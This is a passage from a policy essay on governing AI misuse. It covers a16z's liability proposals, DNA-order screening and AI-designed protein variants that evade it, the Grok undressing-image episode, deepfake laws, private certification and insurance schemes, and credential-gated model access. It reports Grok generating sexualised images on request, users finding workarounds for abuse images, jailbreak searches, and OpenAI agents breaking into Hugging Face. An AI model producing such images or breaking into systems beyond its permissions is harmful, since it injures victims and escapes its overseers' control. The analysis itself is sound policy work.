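A second argument, made by the policy team at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is that governments should punish people who use AI to cause harm and put few requirements on how companies build it. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in how governments regulate them. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes anyone who hurts someone with a hammer, but "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". Fraud and civil-rights violations are already illegal, whether or not they involve AI, and he thinks prosecutors mostly need training and resources to enforce those laws.

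a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* turns this into a legal programme. Courts would presume that a user is liable for what he prompts a system to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption if, for example, the developer had deliberately designed the product for wrongdoing. The guide calls regulating development "a bank shot", while regulating harm "aims straight at the target". It argues that audits and impact assessments cost start-ups more than they cost large companies, relative to their means, and are poor substitutes for measuring harm.

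The guide accepts the objection that suppliers are better placed than users to change a model, but predicts that many of their changes would be too broad, such as refusing whole categories of request. This concern is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false alarms, and it is weaker for narrow subjects where classifiers now wrongly flag very few requests.

The two arguments lead to different policies, though. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the information available to a model. Someone could accept it and still want suppliers to pay for misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think developers should, morally, bear some of the cost. The a16z argument is about who should face legal consequences, and it would apply even to misuse that a model could easily detect. The arguments also differ on what to fund. An email scanner can stop a phishing attack even if no court ever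 identifies the attacker, so evidence that scanners work is not evidence that prosecution works.

The hammer comparison fits open-weight models better than chatbots. A toolmaker can't see what its customers do with a hammer or take it back when they misuse it, and the same is largely true of a developer that publishes an open-weight model. But a company that runs a chatbot handles every request and can refuse the next one. Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which puts punishing harmful uses first, also calls for a national standard on model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

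### Screening DNA orders

Screening by companies that make DNA to order is one of the clearest examples of a defence outside the model. A laboratory sends the company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Before filling an order, many companies use software to compare the sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist looks into what the sequence does and may ask why the customer wants it. These companies also check that the customer is real and has a plausible use for the DNA. A vaccine laboratory can therefore buy a viral gene that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger.

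This check provides the context that a chatbot lacks. It also works regardless of where the customer got the design, including from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

Tests have nevertheless found serious gaps in screening. In *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. They exploited weaknesses that did not depend on AI.

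In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, with altered sequences that might still do the same harm. Screening software often missed these variants because it looks for similarity to known sequences. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers judged this by computer prediction and did not make the toxins, so it is uncertain how many of the variants are actually dangerous.

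Screening software with a 3% miss rate could still deter some attackers. If each order had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who kept trying would have about 32 orders flagged, on average, before one succeeded. Each flagged order would include a customer's name and delivery address, so screening and law enforcement complement each other here if the company reports what it finds. The calculation overstates the number of flagged orders if the attacker can predict which designs the software will miss.

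It also assumes that every company screens. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with common screening rules, have estimated that they hold about 80% of world capacity. Under a 2024 US framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from companies that screen. The framework did not bind private buyers, and an executive order in May 2025 called for replacing it. Some laboratories also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines, without placing an order that a company could screen. Screening is one of Varian's weakest-link systems, because better screening at a careful company achieves little if a careless one will ship the same order.

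### Whether the law can reach misusers

Outside defences can stop a misuser without knowing who he is, but punishment can't. A misuser who weighs risks against rewards will hold back if

*pF* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that he is caught and punished, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what he expects to gain. Suppose a scammer makes $40,000 from a victim, and the police catch one in a hundred such scammers. The penalty would have to be worth more than $4 million to him. Few scammers could pay that, so the law would have to rely on prison or on catching more of them.

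Anonymity and foreign jurisdictions both lower *p*. Suppliers' records can help identify an anonymous scammer, but police can do little with a name if his own government won't arrest him. An offender's lack of money limits *F*, at least for fines, and leaves the victim uncompensated even if the court awards damages. Under the a16z guide's proposal, each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault, which would leave some victims with less compensation. If a court assigned 90% of the blame to a user whom nobody can find, the victim could recover at most 10% of the damages from the supplier.

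Very large harms are even harder to deter. A person who releases a pathogen could cause damage many times greater than any possible penalty, and might not expect to survive. Legislators can respond by punishing preparation, such as trying to buy dangerous DNA, but then the police depend on someone noticing the attempt.

Penalties should work much better against careless misuse than against anonymous criminals. A lawyer who files invented citations has signed the document, works under the court's authority and could lose their licence. Employers can also discipline staff without waiting for the police. The case for regulating use is therefore stronger for professionals and companies.

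### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026, xAI threatened users before it changed its product. Elon Musk's company makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In December 2025 xAI introduced image editing on X, which let users reply to someone's photograph, ask Grok to undress the person, and have Grok post the result publicly. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this abuse used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, making the image in private and posting it elsewhere. Grok let users do all of this with a single public request.

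Interest in Grok's images surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests about 23,000 in all. The Center's definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear, so the 23,000 figure is not an estimate of illegal images.

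X's first public response, on January 3, warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would be treated as if they had uploaded the images themselves (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X described account suspensions and possible legal consequences but no change to Grok. The abuse continued after the warning, and early the following week the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour from Grok over a full day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

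On January 8, X then limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reports that the restriction applied to paying users too, and that X announced location-based blocks. Afterwards Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

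Researchers measured the result in different ways:

| Source | Dates | What they counted | Share of Grok's images or image conversations on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | About half |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
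| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Sexualised images of real people without consent | About 3% |

The two counts in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, give the best comparison because they use the same measure. The second count came at about the time of X's January 14 announcement, so earlier steps probably account for much of the fall. The total number of images was also falling, so the number showing people in minimal attire must have dropped by considerably more than four-fifths.

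The later 3% figure can't be added to this trend, because Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user requested such an image and Grok supplied it. But the abuse did continue. They found about 1,500 cases, spread across all five weeks, among some 50,000 conversations with images. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets.

AI Forensics found that X's changes also left Grok's website and app able to produce full nudity and sexual acts. The group analysed 2,000 user conversations from January 19, and an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity (Euronews, 2026). *Grok'd* reports that analysts at the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, needed only 15 minutes on January 9 to identify two workarounds that users had found for making child abuse images.

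### What the episode says about users and suppliers

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject has agreed to an edit, but these users supplied that information, so the cases don't illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's point about consent. CIR analysed 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on January 7 and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording with no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. A simple filter could have caught many of these. xAI could also have blocked all such edits, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for nude images.

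The company seems to have put little effort into finding out. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok.

The failure of X's warning is weaker evidence against punishing users, because X may not have enforced it. The Jamaica Gleaner article noted that it was unclear whether X had acted against anyone. Some of the images were probably also legal where the users lived. A fair test would need users who believed that police or X would pursue them.

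Some evidence suggests that authorities could have found many of these users. CIR looked up the 20 accounts that made the most abusive requests in its data and found locations for 16 of them, across ten countries. Several were in the United States and Canada, and one each in Britain and Spain. Many of the worst offenders therefore appeared to live in places with working courts, although pursuing them all would involve the laws and police forces of ten countries. The locations are also uncertain. For example, one account that gave its location as the US had connected through X's Russian app.

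CIR points out that the paywall made offenders easier to trace, since most paying users leave billing details. The paywall reduced the number of images and could also have helped the police find whoever made the rest, although critics had objected that X was charging for abuse. A supplier's control can complement penalties in this way, but X would have to share its records and prosecutors would have to use them. Users who pay in cryptocurrency may remain hard to identify.

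Regulators concentrated on the company. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on January 26, and California's attorney general also investigated. CIR reports that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. Reuters reports that Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its changes. X made its main changes within days of the first regulatory actions, so regulatory pressure may have influenced it, but the public outcry may have too.

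Formal enforcement has been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open as of its October 14 update, with no finding against X. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle wrote on December 3 that the Commission's case was also undecided.

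British law also treats the same image differently depending on where someone makes it. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate images shared on X but not the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share or find through search. Someone who requests such an image could still be committing a crime.

### Laws on intimate deepfakes

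Britain had already made it illegal to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including one made with AI. On February 6, 2026, while the Grok investigation was under way, it also became illegal to create such an image or ask for one. Before then, a Grok user could argue that he had only typed a request and that the chatbot's account had published the picture.

Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all US states have laws against intimate deepfakes. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them, with prison sentences of up to two years when the victim is an adult. It also requires platforms to remove reported images. But federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could suppress constitutionally protected speech such as satire.

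Removal rules help victims even when the police never find the person responsible. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US and Britain now require platforms to take down intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. Deadlines address platforms' failure to act on reports. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images worked quickly. But the victim has to find the image first, and others may already have copied it.

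There is little evidence that criminal penalties deter people. Ofcom's updates on the Grok case report no prosecutions of users, and a law's effect depends heavily on how likely offenders think punishment is. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images, often of people they know only from photographs. It compared posts on the board with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other boards used to estimate what would have happened without the TAKE IT DOWN Act. After the Act passed, the requests board had on average about 3,300 more posts than the control, and 86% of sampled posts were requests for sexual deepfakes.

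This does not establish that the law increased demand. The researchers measured how unusual the rise was by ranking the board against nine others. It ranked first, which gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with ten boards. A large deepfake site, Mr. Deepfakes, also closed in 2025 at about the time the Act passed, and some of its users may have moved to 4chan. But a strong deterrent effect should have reduced requests, and the study found no sign of that.

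The EU has put more emphasis on the tools. Its ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions will achieve more than enforcing existing ones, given how long the Grok case has taken. Another difficulty is that the EU's strongest duties on platforms apply only to the largest. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They found manipulated images still online for only eight of them, all women. The wider figure includes people whose names appeared on pages advertising the tools or in old search results.

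Most of this harm is on small sites, many of them offshore, whose operators may be as hard to prosecute as their users. Shultz and colleagues therefore want search engines to remove seized sites from their results, and app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve. Even an owner whom European courts can't reach needs customers to find the site and a way to take their money.

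## The case for markets in safety: certification, auditing and insurance

Deepfake sites attract customers by making images that services with stronger safeguards refuse to make. Most AI companies don't want that kind of business, but they may still earn little by preventing misuse. Some economists and lawyers therefore want governments to change what is profitable, so that companies take precautions without officials having to specify each one. Their main proposals rely on private regulators, certifiers or insurers to check what AI companies do.

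### Why safety may not sell

The victim of a romance scam is usually not a customer of the company whose chatbot wrote the messages. Suppose a safeguard would cost that company $20 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm, of which the company would bear only $5 million through lawsuits and lost business. Leaving it out saves the company $15 million a year but costs society as a whole $80 million. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to make this problem worse. Agents make work cheap to produce, but people still need time to check it, so companies can profit from deploying unverified agents while others bear much of the risk.

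Buyers also can't easily see how safe a product is. FAR.AI had to attack leading models to find out how much their safeguards differed. A customer who tries two chatbots will notice which one writes better, so suppliers compete on that. With a trustworthy certificate, buyers could see which model is safer, but this helps only if they care. A hospital might pay more for a model that keeps patient records private, but it gains almost nothing from one that refuses to write scams for other people.

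Car makers once believed that safety doesn't sell. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later Volvo introduced the three-point belt, let its rivals copy it, and later built its brand around safety. Arbel hopes that an AI company will do the same. Unlike seat belts, however, safeguards against AI misuse mostly protect strangers rather than the people who buy the product.

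Arbel's proposals would partly make up for this difference. He suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10% for customers who use certified AI systems, which would give them a reason to choose a safer model even if they don't care about harm to strangers. He would also give companies tax credits for safety research and favour safer suppliers in government purchasing. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and officials would have to tell safety research from ordinary product development, which is difficult because models often score better on safety tests simply by becoming more capable.

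### Private regulators that compete for clients

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes making AI companies buy regulation from private firms. The government sets the outcomes regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each AI company must hire one, but can choose which and switch later. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the company and can fine it for violations. The government tests the regulator's results and can suspend or revoke its licence.

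In one of their examples, a government might limit how easily malicious users can get into the face-recognition software on commercial drones. A private regulator would decide which security features drone makers need, and the government would check the regulator's work by trying to break in.

Clark and Hadfield want private regulators because investors put far more money and talent into building AI than governments put into regulating it. If companies had to buy regulation, a safety team inside an AI laboratory could leave and sell its tools to the whole industry. Companies might also share more data with a private firm under contract than with a government.

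If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis these agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Clark and Hadfield discuss this failure and propose that private regulators compete on cost and efficiency while the government holds them all to the same outcomes. The government would also have fewer firms to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

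That advantage largely disappears for the most capable models, which only a few companies build. Clark and Hadfield concede that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Their scheme may therefore work better for the many businesses that deploy AI than for the handful that develop leading models.

### Payments that lead to lax checking

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private regulators to look hard for unsafe behaviour. In the model, a regulator chooses between careful and lax checking. Careful checking costs it 1 unit more and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while lax checking catches nobody. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to take precautions.

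The government can offer either of two payments, each worth 1.2 units per company. It pays a "bounty" to regulators only when they catch an unsafe company. It gives a "vigilant" payment to every regulator, but takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows the regulator's net profit in each case.

| How the companies behave | Bounty, careful checking | Bounty, lax checking | Vigilant, careful checking | Vigilant, lax checking |
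|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, lax checking is always more profitable than careful checking. A larger bounty would not solve this. With a bounty of 2 units, careful checking would earn a profit of 0.2 while companies were always unsafe, but companies would respond by behaving well whenever a careful regulator was watching. The regulator would then have nobody to catch and would stop paying for good tests.

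The vigilant payment makes careful checking more profitable in the bottom row, where it actually changes what companies do. The payment *g* has to satisfy

*g* > *c* / (1 − *p*²),

where *c* is the extra cost of careful checking and *p* is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both of two unsafe rivals. When lax checking catches nobody, any payment above 1 is enough. If it caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, so 1.2 would be too little.

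Vigilant payments don't work perfectly either. If companies become safe out of habit, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators can grow complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. In simulations, some regulators remained lax even where careful checking would have done the most good. A payment above about 2.8 would make careful checking profitable even when companies never take precautions, but Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments also lead to heavy regulation of low-risk technologies.

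The government can also take the money back only if it discovers what a regulator has missed, so Bova and colleagues regard private regulators as a complement to public monitoring. Their simulations have 50 regulators and 50 companies that learn by imitating successful rivals, unlike the small group of leading AI developers. But the problem with bounties doesn't depend on these numbers, since it also appears when one regulator works out how companies will respond.

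### Legal protection for companies that join

Clark and Hadfield's scheme would require companies to take part. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws on their idea but makes participation voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which set security and safety standards. A developer that wants a certificate submits to an annual audit. In return, people harmed by its customers' misuse can't sue it for damages unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

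Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks lawsuits over misuse would expose AI developers to almost unlimited claims. He would accept narrower protection from these lawsuits, for example one that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

The protection is worth only as much as a developer would otherwise pay in claims. A developer that expects to pay $30 million a year in misuse claims would spend $10 million on audits and extra precautions to get it, but one that expects to pay $2 million would not join the scheme. Ball's scheme therefore depends on a serious threat of liability, but the effect of that threat on precautions is disputed.

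A certifier can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the certifier's licence. If a certifier loses its licence, every developer it approved loses legal protection. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, because each could lose its protection through the others' failures. He calls withdrawing a licence a blunt instrument, suitable only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use if one certifier covers most of the leading developers, since it would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

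Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that certifiers would be independent when the companies they assess pay them, and he too cites the credit-rating agencies. He adds that certifiers would need licences, access to secret systems and the power to demand information, so the state would still be heavily involved. He also considers it inefficient to certify whole AI systems when the concern is misuse of a few dangerous capabilities. Ball proposes ways to keep certifiers independent, such as requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many can come from the industry. These measures reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the certifier would still have a commercial incentive to keep its clients.

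### When insurance reduces losses

An insurer has a stronger reason to be careful than an auditor, because it pays when something goes wrong. But insurance makes clients less worried about causing harm, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but the company did not fund the study.

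Suppose a developer with $500 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster for which it would be liable. A safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the developer can lose only what it owns, so the safeguard saves it $2.5 million a year on average. With full insurance, the safeguard reduces expected claims by $10 million a year. If the insurer can verify the safeguard and lowers the premium to match, the developer saves four times as much by installing it as it would without insurance. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same and the developer has no financial reason to install it.

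Insurers can also refuse cover, inspect their clients or insist on particular precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require clients to use more than a password to log in. Insurers can do this even when they know too little to calculate exactly how much each precaution reduces the risk.

Trout finds that the results vary widely between industries. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has done little to reduce it and has sometimes made it worse, while insurance against catastrophic pollution such as oil spills seems to have reduced losses. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones. They also do better when they specialise. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Most of the best-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their clients.

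Insurance also prevents more harm when liability is clear and strict. An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing harm or by helping its clients avoid blame, and vague rules make avoiding blame more attractive. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers for their clients, and those lawyers kept damaging information hidden. Long delays between cause and harm also make insurance less effective at prevention. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for higher premiums to prevent it.

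Deliberate misuse is harder to insure than accidents. A kidnapper may prefer an insured victim because he expects a bigger ransom, and hackers change their methods once insurers can price the old ones. Trout concludes that insurers face "significant additional hurdles" in reducing losses from crime. Insurers have nevertheless limited the incentive to kidnap in some kidnap insurance markets, apparently because only a few firms sell the cover. Insurance looks less promising against chatbot fraud, which consists of many small losses caused by people whom neither the insurer nor its client controls.

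### A narrow but deep insurance mandate

Trout thinks the government would have to make AI developers buy insurance, because overconfident companies racing for customers will buy too little. He warns against a broad mandate that requires many companies to hold about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Under such a mandate, insurers would compete for the business, do little to study the risk and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest AI companies would meet the requirement through "captives", insurers that they own and that cover only them, and a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent company.

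He prefers a narrow mandate that requires far more insurance. Only the leading developers would have to buy it, and only for specified catastrophes, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. Each would need about $2 billion or more in cover from a financially strong insurer other than its own captive insurer.

Ordinary insurers would probably not sell this much cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars' worth at 6–10% of the policy limit a year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy, whereas typical cyber insurance costs 0.05–0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to share the risk in a joint underwriting association.

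Either arrangement would probably create a monopoly, which Trout welcomes. An insurer with competitors may pay for safety research and then lose its safer clients to a cheaper rival, while a monopolist keeps the benefit. Clark and Hadfield's scheme instead relies on competition, because private regulators would lose business if they stopped finding better methods. A monopoly owned by the companies it insures could also hold standards down. Trout points out that this is a particular danger when courts judge negligence by common industry practice, because a better practice at one company makes the rest look negligent. Strict liability would remove this motive.

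It is uncertain whether anyone can price these risks. In 2017, cyber insurers paid claims worth only 32% of the premiums they collected, despite two large attacks, one of which cost them about $3 billion. They stayed profitable partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caused ruinous losses in lines of insurance where insurers had not planned for them. Trout infers that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have already identified and bad at foreseeing others, though he notes that governments foresaw neither event.

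### What exists in late 2026

The insurance market is moving in the direction Trout warned about. He reported in December 2025 that insurers appeared to be excluding AI risks from existing policies, and that separate AI cover was likely to follow. He did not expect meaningful cover for catastrophes to be available without government intervention.

Independent auditing has made more progress, at least in law. In July 2026 Illinois made annual outside audits compulsory for major developers of advanced AI. On September 9 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). One, SB 813, requires the state to certify independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems, by January 1, 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). The other, AB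 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from then on (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

California's scheme resembles Ball's but may lack his main incentive, legal protection for certified developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. LegiPlex, a service that summarises legislation, describes an earlier version under which courts would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the enacted framework voluntary and does not list legal protection among its main elements. Without that protection, developers would join mainly for their reputation, or because customers or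 other laws required it.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the voluntary risk framework published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards agency, as the only one in general use. NIST is revising it, and California plans working groups to identify safety standards. Illinois has ordered audits before anyone has settled what a good one involves. The Coalition, which advised legislators on these bills, hopes that AI auditors will resemble accounting firms. It points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. That collapse may have frightened other auditors, but Enron's investors had already lost their money.

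Independence can be hard in practice. In 2026, for example, the evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. This doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few non-profits could pay such a bill themselves. Using a related model also carries a risk, as Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI checks AI, both may have the same blind spots. Public funding is one alternative, and Stan notes that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June.

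### Whether private schemes displace public rules

Legislators could conclude from certificates and insurance policies that AI needs no further attention. Government agencies would then never develop the expertise to regulate it themselves, and would have trouble taking over if the private scheme failed. Trout considers this worry well-founded and says a full answer would need its own paper.

He replies that private and public regulation sometimes strengthen each other. Companies may cooperate with a private regulator because they fear that the government will step in if they don't. Private firms can also try out rules that governments later adopt. US car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags. Arbel makes a similar case for tax credits and prizes. Nobody yet knows which precautions a good AI law should require, and he expects paid safety research to help identify them. Volvo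 fitted its three-point belt nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars.

These examples show that private measures can come before public ones, but not how often they prevent public ones. A law that legislators dropped because an industry scheme seemed good enough would leave little trace. Insurers also had a financial reason to support airbags, which reduced their payouts, but a certifier might oppose public rules that made its certificates unnecessary.

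The 2026 laws show no clear sign of displacement so far. Illinois combined its audits with a requirement that developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California already required developers to disclose safety practices and report some incidents. On the day Newsom signed the two California laws, he and OpenAI, which had supported them, both called for national rules. However, Newsom had vetoed a broader California bill on advanced AI in 2024, and voluntary verification requires much less of developers. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed even the new laws, arguing that separate Californian rules would add to a patchwork.

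Ball's proposal would deliberately displace one public rule by shielding certified developers from most lawsuits over misuse. Other schemes need not do this, but whether they help later legislators depends partly on who can see the results. Illinois has publication requirements for its audits, but insurers would record what they know about AI risk largely in their pricing models, which they have a commercial reason to keep secret.

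## Let verified users do more, and give defenders a head start

Certification and insurance schemes check the companies that supply AI. A supplier can also check its users, and let those with the right credentials do things that it refuses to others. On this view, controls on suppliers and users work best together. A service that knows who its users are can treat a security engineer and a burglar differently, even when both ask the same question.

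The idea predates ChatGPT. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use AI systems without giving them copies, so that developers can restrict what users do and stop them from altering the system. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied this to hacking, proposing that developers block most users' requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but accept them from authorised researchers, subject to identity checks and extra logging.

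### How credentials could decide what a model answers

Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* describes how this could work in general. A supplier and outside experts define categories of sensitive content and choose the credential each one requires. When the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether it falls into one of these categories. If it does, the service checks the user's credentials and either lets the answer through or blocks it and tells the user which credential is missing. Clearly harmful requests are refused no matter who makes them.

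Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this. But someone who wanted to help a virus escape the immune system could ask it too, as one of a series of innocent-looking questions that add up to a request the model would refuse. In his illustrative scheme, basic biology needs no credential, gene-editing protocols need an identity check, and viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. Three users would then get different answers:

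| User | Basic biology | Gene-editing protocols | Viral surface proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account | Answer | Refusal until the user proves their identity | Refusal |
| Student with a checked ID | Answer | Answer | Refusal until the student gets a certificate |
| Hospital researcher with a biosafety certificate | Answer | Answer | Answer, with a record for later audits |

A virology student is a difficult case because they have a good reason to ask. An earlier version of the paper proposed accepting confirmation from a recognised research facility. That would help a student whose university vouched for them, but also a misuser who had enrolled at a university, so choosing a credential involves the same tradeoff as setting a filter's threshold.

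### Why the filter and the credential are complements

Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests about a sensitive area of virology, and 10 of them come from misusers. Each misuse does 300 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. Nine in ten legitimate requests come from people who have the credential, and one misuser in ten has obtained it too. Counting in units of one legitimate answer, the possible policies compare as follows:

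| Policy | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check credentials but answer everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 3,000 | 9,990 | −6,990 |
| Refuse everyone who lacks the credential | 2,700 | 999 | 1,701 |

Here, the two controls are worth having only together. The credential check is valuable because it allows 8,991 legitimate requests that the filter would otherwise block, although it also lets through one misuse that a total ban would have stopped. The formula for independent layers counts only misuses, so it can't show this kind of complementarity.

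The result depends more than one might expect on whether honest users have the credential. If fewer than about 73% of legitimate requests came from people with it, the scheme would do more harm than good. The scheme would still be slightly worthwhile even if six of the ten misusers obtained a credential.

Checking identity also makes bans and penalties more effective. A misuser who needs hundreds of accounts to find a jailbreak would need hundreds of identities, and police who ask the supplier for records would get a name. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user.

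He argues that suppliers could start by offering verification for requests they already refuse. Legitimate users would lose nothing, since they could accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. Safety need not suffer if the credential is hard enough for misusers to get, though he doesn't test whether it would be. Requiring credentials for answers that anyone can now get would burden legitimate users more, but he estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests.

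That figure is low because few people ask about pathogens. Many more people want help with affectionate messages, and a supplier using verification to prevent romance scams would have to demand credentials from all of them. Even then, the credentials wouldn't show whether a sender was sincere.

The supplier also needs a reliable way to sort answers into categories. Classifiers can do this today, but a misuser may be able to fool one that is less capable than the model it checks. Wybitul suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in a small module inside the model. The module would switch on when the model needed that knowledge, triggering the credential check. A misuser who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model.

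### The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run

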